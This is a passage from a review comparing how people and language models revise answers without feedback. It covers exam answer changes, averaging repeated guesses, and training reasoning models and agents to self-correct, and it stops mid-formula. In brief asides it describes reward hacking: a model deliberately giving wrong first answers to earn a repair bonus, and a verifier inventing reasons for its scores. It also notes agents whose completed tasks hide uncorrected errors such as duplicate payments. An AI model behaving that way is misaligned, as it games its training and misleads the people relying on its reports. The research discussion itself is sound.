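Without feedback, the extra evidence has to come from information the person already has. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, review experiments in which it came from information the brain had not finished processing. In one, people watched moving dots and pushed a handle towards a target on the left or right. The dots disappeared as soon as the hand moved, yet people sometimes changed direction on the way, more often from the wrong target to the correct one than the reverse. The last moments of the display had arrived too late to affect the first choice but in time to correct it.

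Experiments since the 1960s have also shown that people reliably detect and correct their own errors when they have to answer easy questions quickly. They do so less reliably if the question is visible only briefly or another follows immediately. Both changes leave less opportunity for further processing, so the decline is good evidence that the corrections depend on it.

People are rarely certain they have made a mistake when the task is difficult rather than rushed. More time helps someone who answered before using everything they knew, but it helps much less if they misunderstood the problem.

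### Leniency towards one's own arguments

People can also accept an argument because it is their own, even when they know enough to reject it. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) gave 237 people five logic problems and asked them to explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again with an answer and explanation attributed to another participant, and could change their own answer.

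On one problem, the researchers secretly presented each participant's answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's own. Of the 47% of participants who did not report noticing the swap, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often (66%) than their arguments for right ones (41%).

A second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether seeing a problem again was enough to help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Participants first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds. They changed only 13% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones. Later, the participants who missed the swap, and so took their own arguments for someone else's, rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones. Because seeing the problem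 again had not made them more discriminating, the improvement apparently came from thinking the arguments were someone else's.

The share of right answers among those who missed the swap also rose, from 41% to 62% in the first experiment and from 43% to 64% in the second. These gains are not a fair measure of self-correction, because whenever a participant's real answer was wrong, the researchers told them they had given the right one. Sticking with "their" answer would therefore correct the mistake. If participants in the first experiment had rejected 56% of arguments regardless of quality, accuracy would still have risen to about 51%.

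The swap also changed both who seemed to have written the argument and which answer participants believed they had given. Some may have rejected the argument because they wanted to stick with that answer rather than because they read it more critically. The results exclude everyone who noticed the swap, and those people were more likely to have answered correctly. The remaining participants may have paid less attention to their first answers, so the size of the effect may not apply to people in general.

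People tend to favour an answer they think is theirs, even when there is no argument to evaluate. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them another person's estimates and let them revise their own. On one or two questions, the researchers presented the participant's own estimate as the other person's, and a different estimate as the participant's. In all four experiments, participants who didn't notice the swap favoured the number they believed was theirs. They could not have been relying on the reasons behind their original estimate, since those reasons supported the other number.

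People favored an answer they had never given when it was falsely labeled as theirs. Language models may differ, since in Khullar and colleagues' tests, just telling them who wrote the code had little effect on their ratings of it.

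## When does revising without feedback help people?

Revising without feedback helps people most when they change only a few answers, or when they combine their first and second attempts instead of keeping only the second. In exams, people correct more mistakes than they introduce, but the gain is tiny. When they estimate a number twice, the second guess is on average less accurate than the first, but the mean of the two is more accurate than either.

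### Changing answers in exams

Students often hear that they should stick with their first answer in a multiple-choice exam. *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review* reports that 83% of the directors surveyed had been told that changing an answer was likely to hurt. Most of the studies it reviewed found the opposite.

Ouyang, Harik and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, analysed the records of 27,830 people taking a US medical licensing exam. In one block of about 44 questions, examinees returned to an average of 16 questions and changed 1.4 answers, or 8.8% of those revisited. Per examinee, an average of 0.59 answers changed from wrong to right, 0.40 from right to wrong and 0.38 from one wrong option to another. Examinees therefore corrected 1.48 answers for every right answer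 they changed to a wrong one, and the ratio was almost the same in a later block.

The net gain was 0.19 right answers per examinee, or about one for every five people. Among those who changed at least one answer, 45% raised their score and 28% lowered it.

Suppose an examinee gets 33 of 44 questions right at first, then on average corrects 0.59 wrong answers and spoils 0.40 right ones. The correction rate is 5.4% (0.59 of 11), and the corruption rate is 1.2% (0.40 of 33). At 75% accuracy, revision helps only if the correction rate is more than 3 times the corruption rate, and here it is 4.4 times. On these figures, revision helps because examinees spoil very few right answers, even though they also correct few wrong ones.

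Stronger examinees revised better:

| Group | Questions revisited | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed comfortably | 17.9 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.58 |
| Passed more narrowly | 14.6 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 1.44 |
| Failed | 12.1 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.28 |

All three groups changed about the same number of answers from right to wrong. The strongest group corrected the most wrong answers, although it had the fewest to correct. Its members also revisited more questions, perhaps because they had more time left.

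A 2011 study concluded that changing answers lowers scores once a test-taker's ability is taken into account. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) presents that conclusion as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in a whole population reverses within its subgroups. But the researchers who conducted the 2011 study retracted their results because of an error in the data analysis. According to Ouyang and colleagues, a reanalysis found that 76% of the examinees had improved their scores by changing answers. The licensing exam shows no reversal either, since repairs outnumbered losses at every level of ability.

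Examinees might do even better if they changed more answers, or they might gain only because they change so few. Ouyang and colleagues point out that they cannot tell which from their data, since people who have learned to be cautious may change an answer only when they feel sure. Bauer, Kopp and Fischer (2007), in *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt*, tested this with 79 medical students taking a 78-question exam. They told 41 randomly chosen students that changing an answer once, when in doubt, tends to help. Those students changed an average of 4.8 answers, compared with 3.3 in the other group. They gained an average of 1.8 points from their changes, compared with 0.9 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The advice did no visible harm, but the study was too small to show whether it helped.

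The students' first changes drew on real knowledge. When they replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right more than 60% of the time, compared with 25% for a blind guess among the four remaining options of a typical question. Further changes to the same question achieved almost nothing, and 78% of them went from one wrong option to another. Bauer and colleagues think the students were mostly guessing by then.

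### Giving a first answer more thought

Psychologists use two-response experiments to measure how further thought changes a first answer. In one design, described in *Adieu Bias*, people memorise a pattern of four dots in a grid, then have three seconds to answer a reasoning problem while remembering the pattern. Afterwards they give a second, slower answer to the same problem. The time limit and memory task leave little room for deliberation in the first answer, so any change should come from the thinking that follows.

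In *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, people's deliberated estimates of quantities were closer to the truth than their gut estimates in 62.9% of cases. People underestimated in 79.6% of their gut answers but only 53.7% of their deliberated ones, so deliberation removed most of a shared bias. The evidence is not especially strong, because the reduction in the size of the errors became significant only after the researchers corrected and cleaned the data.

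A rushed first answer is also easy to improve. Much of the gain may come from letting people finish thinking after the experimenter cut them short, just as some of Self-Refine's gains came from weak first prompts. Extra thought seems to help people less if they have already had time to think. When Trouche and colleagues asked people to write an argument for a quick answer and then let them reconsider, participants changed wrong answers only slightly more often than right ones.

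People can also fail to repair a mistake they know about. The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, people got 2.7 of eight such questions right on average. When the researchers told them which answers were wrong and let them try again, the average rose to 3.9.

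That second attempt relied on external feedback and could not turn right answers into wrong ones. Even so, people corrected an average of only 1.2 of their 5.3 wrong answers, or 23%. Some of the first errors were careless, but the researchers attribute those that remained to weak math skills. Like models, people may therefore fail to notice an error or not know how to fix it.

### The crowd within

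People can also keep both answers and combine them. Psychologists call the benefit of doing so the crowd within, after the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many people's estimates beats most of the individual ones. In an experiment Edward Vul and Harold Pashler published in 2008, people answered eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Then, without advance notice, they had to give a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later.

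Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again*, using a method and analysis they had registered in advance. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the guesses and the correct percentages.

| Experiment | Second guess made | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two | Reduction from first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
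| Vul and Pashler | Immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues | Immediately | 589 | 615 | 541 | 8% |
| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks later | 517 | 589 | 467 | 10% |

Averaging helped in all four groups. Two other attempts to repeat the immediate version found smaller reductions, of 4% and 2%, and the 2% reduction was not significant.

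Averaging works best when the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. The share of airports in the United States was about 32% at the time of the replication. Someone who guesses 20% and then 40% is off by 12 and 8 points, but their average is off by only 2. If the second guess is 10%, the average is 15%, which is worse than the first guess. For any two guesses with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$,

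$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2} - \frac{(e_1-e_2)^2}{4}.$$

The average of the two guesses therefore always has a smaller squared error than the mean of their individual squared errors, and this advantage grows as the guesses differ more. The average is more accurate than the first guess only if this advantage outweighs any loss from a worse second guess.

The formula helps explain why the evidence on delay is mixed. Waiting three weeks doubled the improvement over the first guess in the original experiment but made no significant difference in the replication. The last term of the formula, which measures how far apart the guesses were, rose with delay in both experiments, from 88.5 to 129 in the original and from 61 to 86 in the replication. But in the replication, the delayed second guesses were also much less accurate than the first, which cancelled most of the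 benefit. Neither study was designed to test this combined measure, so the effect of delay remains uncertain.

A more recent experiment found little benefit from waiting. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had people decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Each participant rated the same 80 pairs three times, on a scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". When all three rounds took place in one session, accuracy was 81.8%, 81.0% and 80.8%, so practice did not help. Averaging each person's three ratings raised accuracy to 84.0%, while averaging the ratings of three different people raised it to 88.5%.

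Repeating the judgments helped only when a person's answers were combined, because people made different mistakes each time. They judged about 81% of the pairs correctly in any one round but only 65.5% correctly in all three. A person's ratings still correlated more with each other (about 0.7) than with other people's (about 0.54), so other people's answers had more to add. In a second experiment, with a week between rounds, the correlation between a person's own ratings fell only slightly, to about 0.66. That may be why the delay didn't further improve the main measure, the ability to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

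Asking someone else also helps more than guessing again when people estimate quantities. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, asked 285 people to estimate facts about animals, such as a tiger's lifespan, and later to estimate them again. They averaged each person's first estimate with either that person's second estimate or another participant's first one. Using the other participant's estimate gave the better result about 50% of the time, using the person's own gave the better result about 43% of the time, and the rest were ties. The advantage is modest, and someone with nobody to ask can still gain a little from a second guess.

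### Learning from one's own confidence

Practice without feedback can improve people's ability at a task as well as their individual answers. In *Mesolimbic confidence signals guide perceptual learning in the absence of external feedback* (Guggenmos, Wilbertz and colleagues, 2016), 29 women judged which way a faint striped patch tilted, and nobody told them whether they were right. After one training session, they could judge fainter patches than before, but only for tilts around the axis they had practised, either horizontal or vertical. Some of this improvement remained ten weeks later.

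Guggenmos and colleagues propose that confidence takes the place of a reward. In their model, a judgement that feels more certain than usual strengthens the brain connections that produced it, and one that feels less certain weakens them. Brain scans fit this account, showing that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards, rose and fell with the difference between a person's current and usual confidence. People with a stronger signal on the left side of this region tended to improve more, with a correlation of 0.40, but the link was weaker and not significant on the right side. These correlations can't establish that confidence caused the learning.

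If confidence acts as a reward, people whose confidence better distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones should learn more. Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2018), in *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*, tested this with 65 people who decided which of two circles contained more dots. A shape appeared before each pair of circles. One shape meant that the left circle would have more dots 75% of the time, another favoured the right circle, and a third was uninformative. Without feedback, 35 people worked out what all three shapes meant.

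In a separate session, participants rated their confidence in each answer. The successful learners scored 0.97 on a measure of discrimination that adjusts for skill at the task, and the others scored 0.76. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.042), but it persisted with several other measures and after adjusting for memory and initial accuracy. The shapes could also mislead the successful learners, whose accuracy was 65.7% when a shape pointed to the wrong circle and 79.8% when it pointed to the right one.

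Confidence can also reinforce a belief without making it more accurate. In *The value of confidence* (Ptasczynski, Steinecker and colleagues, 2022), 64 people learned which symbols paid the most by choosing between pairs of them and seeing the rewards. The researchers then hid the rewards for 5 to 15 choices, during which people became more confident but not more accurate.

The model that best fitted their choices updates the value $v_i$ of the chosen symbol by

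$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \gamma\,(c-\bar c),$$

where $c$ is the person's confidence in the choice, $\bar c$ is their usual confidence and $\gamma$ sets how strongly confidence affects value. Suppose someone mistakenly values symbol A at 20 and symbol B at 18, and $\gamma$ is 5. They choose A with a confidence of 0.8, when their usual level is 0.6. A's value rises to 21, although they have learned nothing new about it. The gap between A and B is now wider, so the next choice of A will feel more certain and may push its value up again.

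The rise in confidence is better established than this explanation for it. The model also predicts a slight improvement in accuracy that did not happen, and people's direct ratings of the symbols did not move apart significantly. Still, the contrast with the striped patches makes sense, because every new patch gives the viewer visual evidence, whereas choosing between symbols without seeing the rewards gives no evidence about how rewarding each symbol is. With the patches, confidence can help sort the useful parts of that evidence from the noise.

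### How people and models compare

Examinees choose which answers to change, and they keep more than nine in ten of the answers they revisit. Models in self-correction experiments usually have to reconsider every answer. Llama 3.1 70B, which lost accuracy on BoolQ in Zhang's tests, had correction and corruption rates several times higher than those of the examinee in the worked example. Examinees' caution leaves some errors uncorrected, but it protects the answers they already have right.

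Instructions to find fault can have a similar effect on people and models. Gomilsek and colleagues told some participants to assume that their first estimate was "off the mark", think of reasons why, and estimate again. Others simply had the chance to give a new estimate. The researchers then averaged each person's two estimates and checked whether the typical error had fallen:

| Instruction | Error fell | No change | Error rose |
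|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the first estimate was wrong | 44% of people | 22% | 34% |
| Estimate two similar animals first | 29% | 60% | 11% |
| Change the estimate if you like | 15% | 81% | 4% |

Telling people to assume they had made a mistake led to more improvements but also to far more losses, much as forceful prompts did in Zhang's experiments. Their second estimates became slightly less accurate with this instruction. They became slightly more accurate when people first thought of two similar animals, which gave them something new to reason from. That difference disappeared when the researchers left out the most extreme results, so it is uncertain which method works better.

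People also rarely start a second attempt in the same state as the first. An examinee may remember a fact an hour later, or notice a clue in another question. In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, partly separate evidence of this kind lets people recognise their own errors. A language model's second pass uses the same parameters as its first, so it can carry out a check it skipped the first time but can't recall a fact it never learned.

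Waiting doesn't help a model, because its parameters don't change between calls. The closest equivalents are starting a new conversation, which hides the earlier answer, and drawing a new random sample. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, hiding the first answer made Google's Gemma 3 12B much more likely to change its answer. Among people given neutral instructions in a study by Gomilsek and colleagues, hiding the first answer raised the share of estimates that fell on opposite sides of the truth from 7% to 12%, but did not measurably affect how often averaging helped.

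For both people and models, combining separate attempts is often safer than revising one. Voting did better than self-correction in Huang and colleagues' tests, and averaging three judgements of the same faces raised people's accuracy by about two points in Carragher and Hancock's experiment. Combining helped in both cases because the errors varied between attempts. The face experiment is also clearer evidence for the value of a second judge than Song's study of code review, where the second model may have been more capable. Carragher and Hancock drew their groups of three from the same participants, so the other judges were no more skilled on average.

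Explicit criteria help when the reviser can apply them. People assess their own language skills more accurately when they have criteria, and models do well when they can check an answer against a list of conditions. Writing is harder, because a reviser given a criterion such as "depth of ideas" knows what to look for but not necessarily how to achieve it. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5's essays improved little despite both criteria and written suggestions. A person revising an essay may also judge the draft accurately but be unable to turn a general criterion into a better sentence.

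The strongest medical examinees gained about twice as many correct answers from revision as those who failed, while stronger models, which had fewer errors left to fix, often gained less than weaker ones. Examinees changed so few answers that even the best still had plenty of errors to fix, and stronger examinees' greater knowledge helped them choose which answers to change.

In the crowd-within experiments, people had to make a second guess that differed from their first, even if they still believed the first. This is the nearest human equivalent to making a model revise every answer. If people had replaced their first guesses with their second ones, as a self-critique loop does, their mean squared error would have risen by 4% to 15%.

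## Have newer models learned to check themselves as they work?

Newer models have learned to check themselves to some extent. Reasoning models test and revise their steps without being asked, and they recover from inserted mistakes much better than older models do. But most of their checks only confirm what they have already written, and training seems to have improved their first answers more than their corrections. Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, rarely undo an earlier error.

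Models learn to check their work mainly through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it leads to a reward. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with an answer key. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable. If attempts that include a recheck are right more often, rechecking becomes more common, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

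The answer key is external feedback, but the model no longer has it after training, so any correction it makes in use is intrinsic. Such a model can be evidence that external feedback teaches models to judge their own work without it later, but not that the model could have learned this from its own judgements alone, or that the skill extends to work that has no answer key.

### Training a second attempt

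SCoRe, a method from Google DeepMind, was an early success. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Each example paired a wrong answer by Gemini 1.5 Flash to a competition maths problem with a right one that followed it. Some pairs were the model's own successful revisions, and the researchers made others by combining separate answers. The last two columns give shares of all problems, not correction and corruption rates.

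| Training | First answer right (%) | Second answer right (%) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful revisions, plus right answers kept right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Artificial pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Artificial pairs, plus right answers kept right | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
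| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why imitation failed. First, the examples contained the original model's mistakes, but training changed which mistakes the model made, so it got better at correcting the old ones and worse at correcting its new ones. Second, the model could do well in training by giving its best answer first and then leaving it unchanged, as happened in the fifth row.

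Ordinary reinforcement learning solves the problem of outdated mistakes, because the model practises on its current answers. But it still allows the model to repeat a good first answer instead of learning to improve a bad one. SCoRe discourages this in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for its second answer, with a penalty if its first answers drift from those of the original model. It therefore has to learn to change answers.
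2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus for improvement. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total, leaving aside a smaller penalty for drifting from the original model, is

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the reward is 3 for repairing a wrong answer, 2 for keeping a right one, 0 for leaving a wrong one and −1 for spoiling a right one. In principle, this could teach a model to give a wrong first answer so that it can earn more by repairing it. But first-answer accuracy in maths rose, so that doesn't seem to have happened there.

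The correction rate rose from about 10% to 14.5%, while the corruption rate fell from 30% to 2.3%. Kumar and colleagues describe the change as a 15.6-point improvement, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from corrupting fewer correct answers. On programming problems, where the model could not see or run the tests, a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its second.

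Combining SCoRe's revisions with majority voting also worked better than voting alone, with 32 answers per problem in both cases. Voting over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 solutions, revising each one once and then voting raised it by 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision, so further rounds might not help.

### Reflection without instructions

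In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a simpler method, with no separate second attempt. Its experimental model R1-Zero wrote its reasoning and then its answer, and earned rewards only for a right answer in the required format. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and training compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

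Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, $A_i$ is +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its reasoning grew much longer, and at one point it began to use the word "wait" far more often. In one example, it stopped partway through solving an equation, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and started again from the beginning.

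The example shows that training can produce text that reads like self-correction, but not how much the restarts contributed to the rise in accuracy.

### How often checking changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured this contribution in eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks. They used another model to find every answer that appeared in the reasoning, then compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the reflections between answers left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

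Even a perfect checker will mostly confirm a model's first answer if that answer is right 85% of the time, so a high share of confirmations is not a fault in itself. Stopping the model at its first answer is a better test of whether further reflection helps. When Kang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Reflection had therefore corrected, on balance, about a fifth of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong.

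Reinforcement learning mainly improved the first answer. In two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after this training, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Supervised training on more examples of successful correction did not make models more likely to correct a wrong answer, even when the researchers raised the share of such examples from 0% to 100%.

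These figures leave out checks made before the first answer, which could be part of the reason that answer improved. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, looked at individual steps throughout the reasoning. Reflection often made up a third or more of all steps, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks found nothing wrong. The remaining one to three in every 20 rechecks made corrections, which could matter in a long solution. But the models reflected more on an easier benchmark than on AIME problems, so they don't seem to check more where errors are most likely.

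*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from comparing the first complete solution in a model's reasoning with the later ones. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, later solutions replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME problems, 15.5% of cases went from right to wrong and 5.4% from wrong to right, excluding cases in which both solutions were right. Yet in Kang and colleagues' experiment, stopping the same model at its first answer to these problems lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 65.0%. The two results may be compatible, because a model can write a wrong second solution and still submit the first. The stopping experiment is more relevant to someone who uses only the final answer.

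Changes of strategy are rarer than rechecks. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found them in about 6% of over a million reasoning traces, mostly from small models. On maths problems, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was right in 14.4% of the traces with a change and 32.7% of those without. Much of this gap arises because models change strategy more often on hard problems. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 percentage points, some of which may remain because models change strategy when an attempt is already going badly.

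D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also prompted the model to reconsider every answer. This raised its accuracy in maths from 32.2% to 40.6%, but only because two-thirds of its original answers were wrong. The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones.

### Recovering from inserted errors

Researchers can test recovery more directly by putting a mistake into a model's unfinished reasoning. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the original model continued as if it had written the altered text itself. In a second version, a different model wrote the beginning. The table gives accuracy on grade-school maths problems.

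| Model | No inserted error (%) | Error in its own reasoning | Error in another model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

Only QwQ and R1 were reasoning models. Llama and Qwen recovered in more than 40% of cases without reasoning training, so reinforcement learning probably strengthens an ability that large models already have. That ability can be fragile. QwQ recovered much less often when the solution began in another model's style, and Silver and colleagues report that an unfamiliar style often failed to trigger its usual self-checking.

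Later reasoning models are more robust. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false facts, faulty steps and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine models. The models still usually reached the right answer, though recovery could more than double the length of their reasoning. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seem to help. When another model paraphrased the reasoning without changing its meaning, the models expressed less doubt and became less accurate.

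Von Recum and colleagues also repeated Tyen and colleagues' test, in which a model has to find the first mistake in a solution. OpenAI's o3 averaged 84% over the five tasks, compared with 52.9% for GPT-4 in the original study. Training for reasoning probably accounts for part of the improvement, since the reasoning version of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters averaged 65%, while the ordinary version averaged 47%.

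But inserted errors are easier to overcome than a model's own. In one of Silver and colleagues' examples, the altered reasoning set overtime pay at 1.5 times the normal rate, although the model could still see the question, which set it at 1.2 times. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, whereas a model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems it finds hard.

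Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how models recover from inserted errors and from their own. After the researchers inserted an arithmetic mistake into grade-school problems, three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their written reasoning ended in a wrong one. Without an inserted mistake, reasoning that ended in a wrong answer led to a right final answer only about 7% to 11% of the time. High recovery rates from inserted errors therefore can't be used to estimate how often models correct their own errors in ordinary work.

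### Learning to grade one's own proofs

A proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, and a correct conclusion can rest on faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier to assess proofs. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed, and the verifier learned to match these scores. It could receive the full reward for giving a bad proof a low score even if it invented the reason, so the researchers trained another model to check whether the faults it described were real.

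The model that wrote the proofs was initially a poor judge of them. When asked to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then rewarded it for honest assessment as well as for good proofs. If $s$ is the verifier's score, $s'$ the model's score for its own proof and $m$ the quality of its written assessment, the reward for a response in the required format is

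$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0. If it gives the proof a score of 0 and describes the faults accurately, it earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore earns more by assessing a bad proof accurately than by calling it perfect, but it earns far more by fixing the proof.

After training, the same model wrote, assessed and revised proofs without outside help. The proofs improved as Shao and colleagues allowed more attempts, up to eight, and those the model rated highest were much better than average. The final verifier scored the proofs, but it came from the same training process, so it may miss some of the same errors as the model.

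The competition results are stronger evidence because mathematicians graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It started with 64 proofs for each problem, assessed each one 64 times and revised the most promising for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues did not compare this with using the same computation only to write new proofs, so the results don't isolate how much revision helped. They do show that training can make self-assessment useful on work that is hard to check, once human experts have set the standard.

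### Agents and errors that persist

An agent's mistakes can change things outside the conversation. If it enables roaming on the wrong phone line, the software reports success, and roaming stays on even if the agent later corrects its reasoning. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (*SecondChance*, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own while handling customer requests, phone and banking services, and personal apps. They saved the conversation and the state of the software just after each error, then had 12 models continue from there, producing 5,760 continuations.

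Each model continued with no help, with a notice that something had gone wrong, with the error's location, or with guidance on repairing it. To recover completely, the model had to correct the error, avoid other damage and finish the task. In the tests with a simulated user, it also had to follow the rules and tell the user about the error.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol corrected the error (%) | GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely | All models corrected the error | All models recovered completely |
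|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Notice of an error | 21 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Location of the error | 27 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Repair guidance | 43 | 27 | 11 | 5 |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best of the 12 models. Fifteen of the errors were impossible to fix, and the researchers found no fix for another 57. In the two environments that every model attempted, the best model, when given guidance, recovered completely from fixable errors 54% of the time.

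In most runs, the model continued from another model's error, so *SecondChance* tests recovery from errors in general, not just self-correction. A model might notice another model's error more easily than its own, because it may not share the misunderstanding that caused it. Only in the unaided condition did the model receive no external feedback about the error.

A model could notice an error and still fail to correct it. In the phone and banking tests, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its runs without repair guidance, but it corrected the error in only 24% to 37% of runs, depending on the help it received. No other model told the user in more than 6% of runs. Completing the task could also hide an uncorrected error. In the personal-app tests, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, including some duplicate payments.

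### Repeated repair of programs

Repeated program repair has a similar limit. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* studies GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over up to ten repair attempts. Just over half of the improvement came on the first attempt. Of the programs the models never fixed, 38% to 49% stayed the same through all ten attempts. Showing the model its full history of attempts did not help overall, and on the hardest problems it lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 points.

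The model was 36 times as likely to repair a failed program if at least one of its other first attempts at the same task had passed. Repair therefore worked mostly on tasks the model could already solve some of the time, where writing a new program from scratch might also have succeeded.

These results don't measure self-critique alone. The benchmarks score programs by running them, and the model may still have received information from those runs in the "critique only" condition, which limits how much history it sees. In SCoRe's programming test, by contrast, the model saw no test results.

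Running a program exposes some faults better than others. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly but struggled with faulty logic. An error message usually identifies a syntax error or crash, while a program with faulty logic can run normally and return the wrong result. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over repeated attempts, whereas the other models stopped improving early.

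## Can a model train itself on its own judgements?

A model can improve by training on its own judgements, and on some reasoning tasks it improves almost as much as it would with an answer key. Most of the gain comes from the model giving right answers more consistently where it already gave them some of the time. The same process reinforces the model's errors when it judges them favourably, and after long training the model can rate its own work more highly while its accuracy collapses.

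### How the loop works

Closed-loop self-training replaces the answer key used to train DeepSeek-R1 with the model's own scores:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. The same model scores the answers.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.
4. The updated model returns to step 1.

A bad judgement in self-training changes the model's parameters, so it can affect answers to other questions and the model's later judgements, whereas in a revision loop it spoils only one answer.

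Some versions use the method behind DeepSeek-R1, which compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. For a question $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

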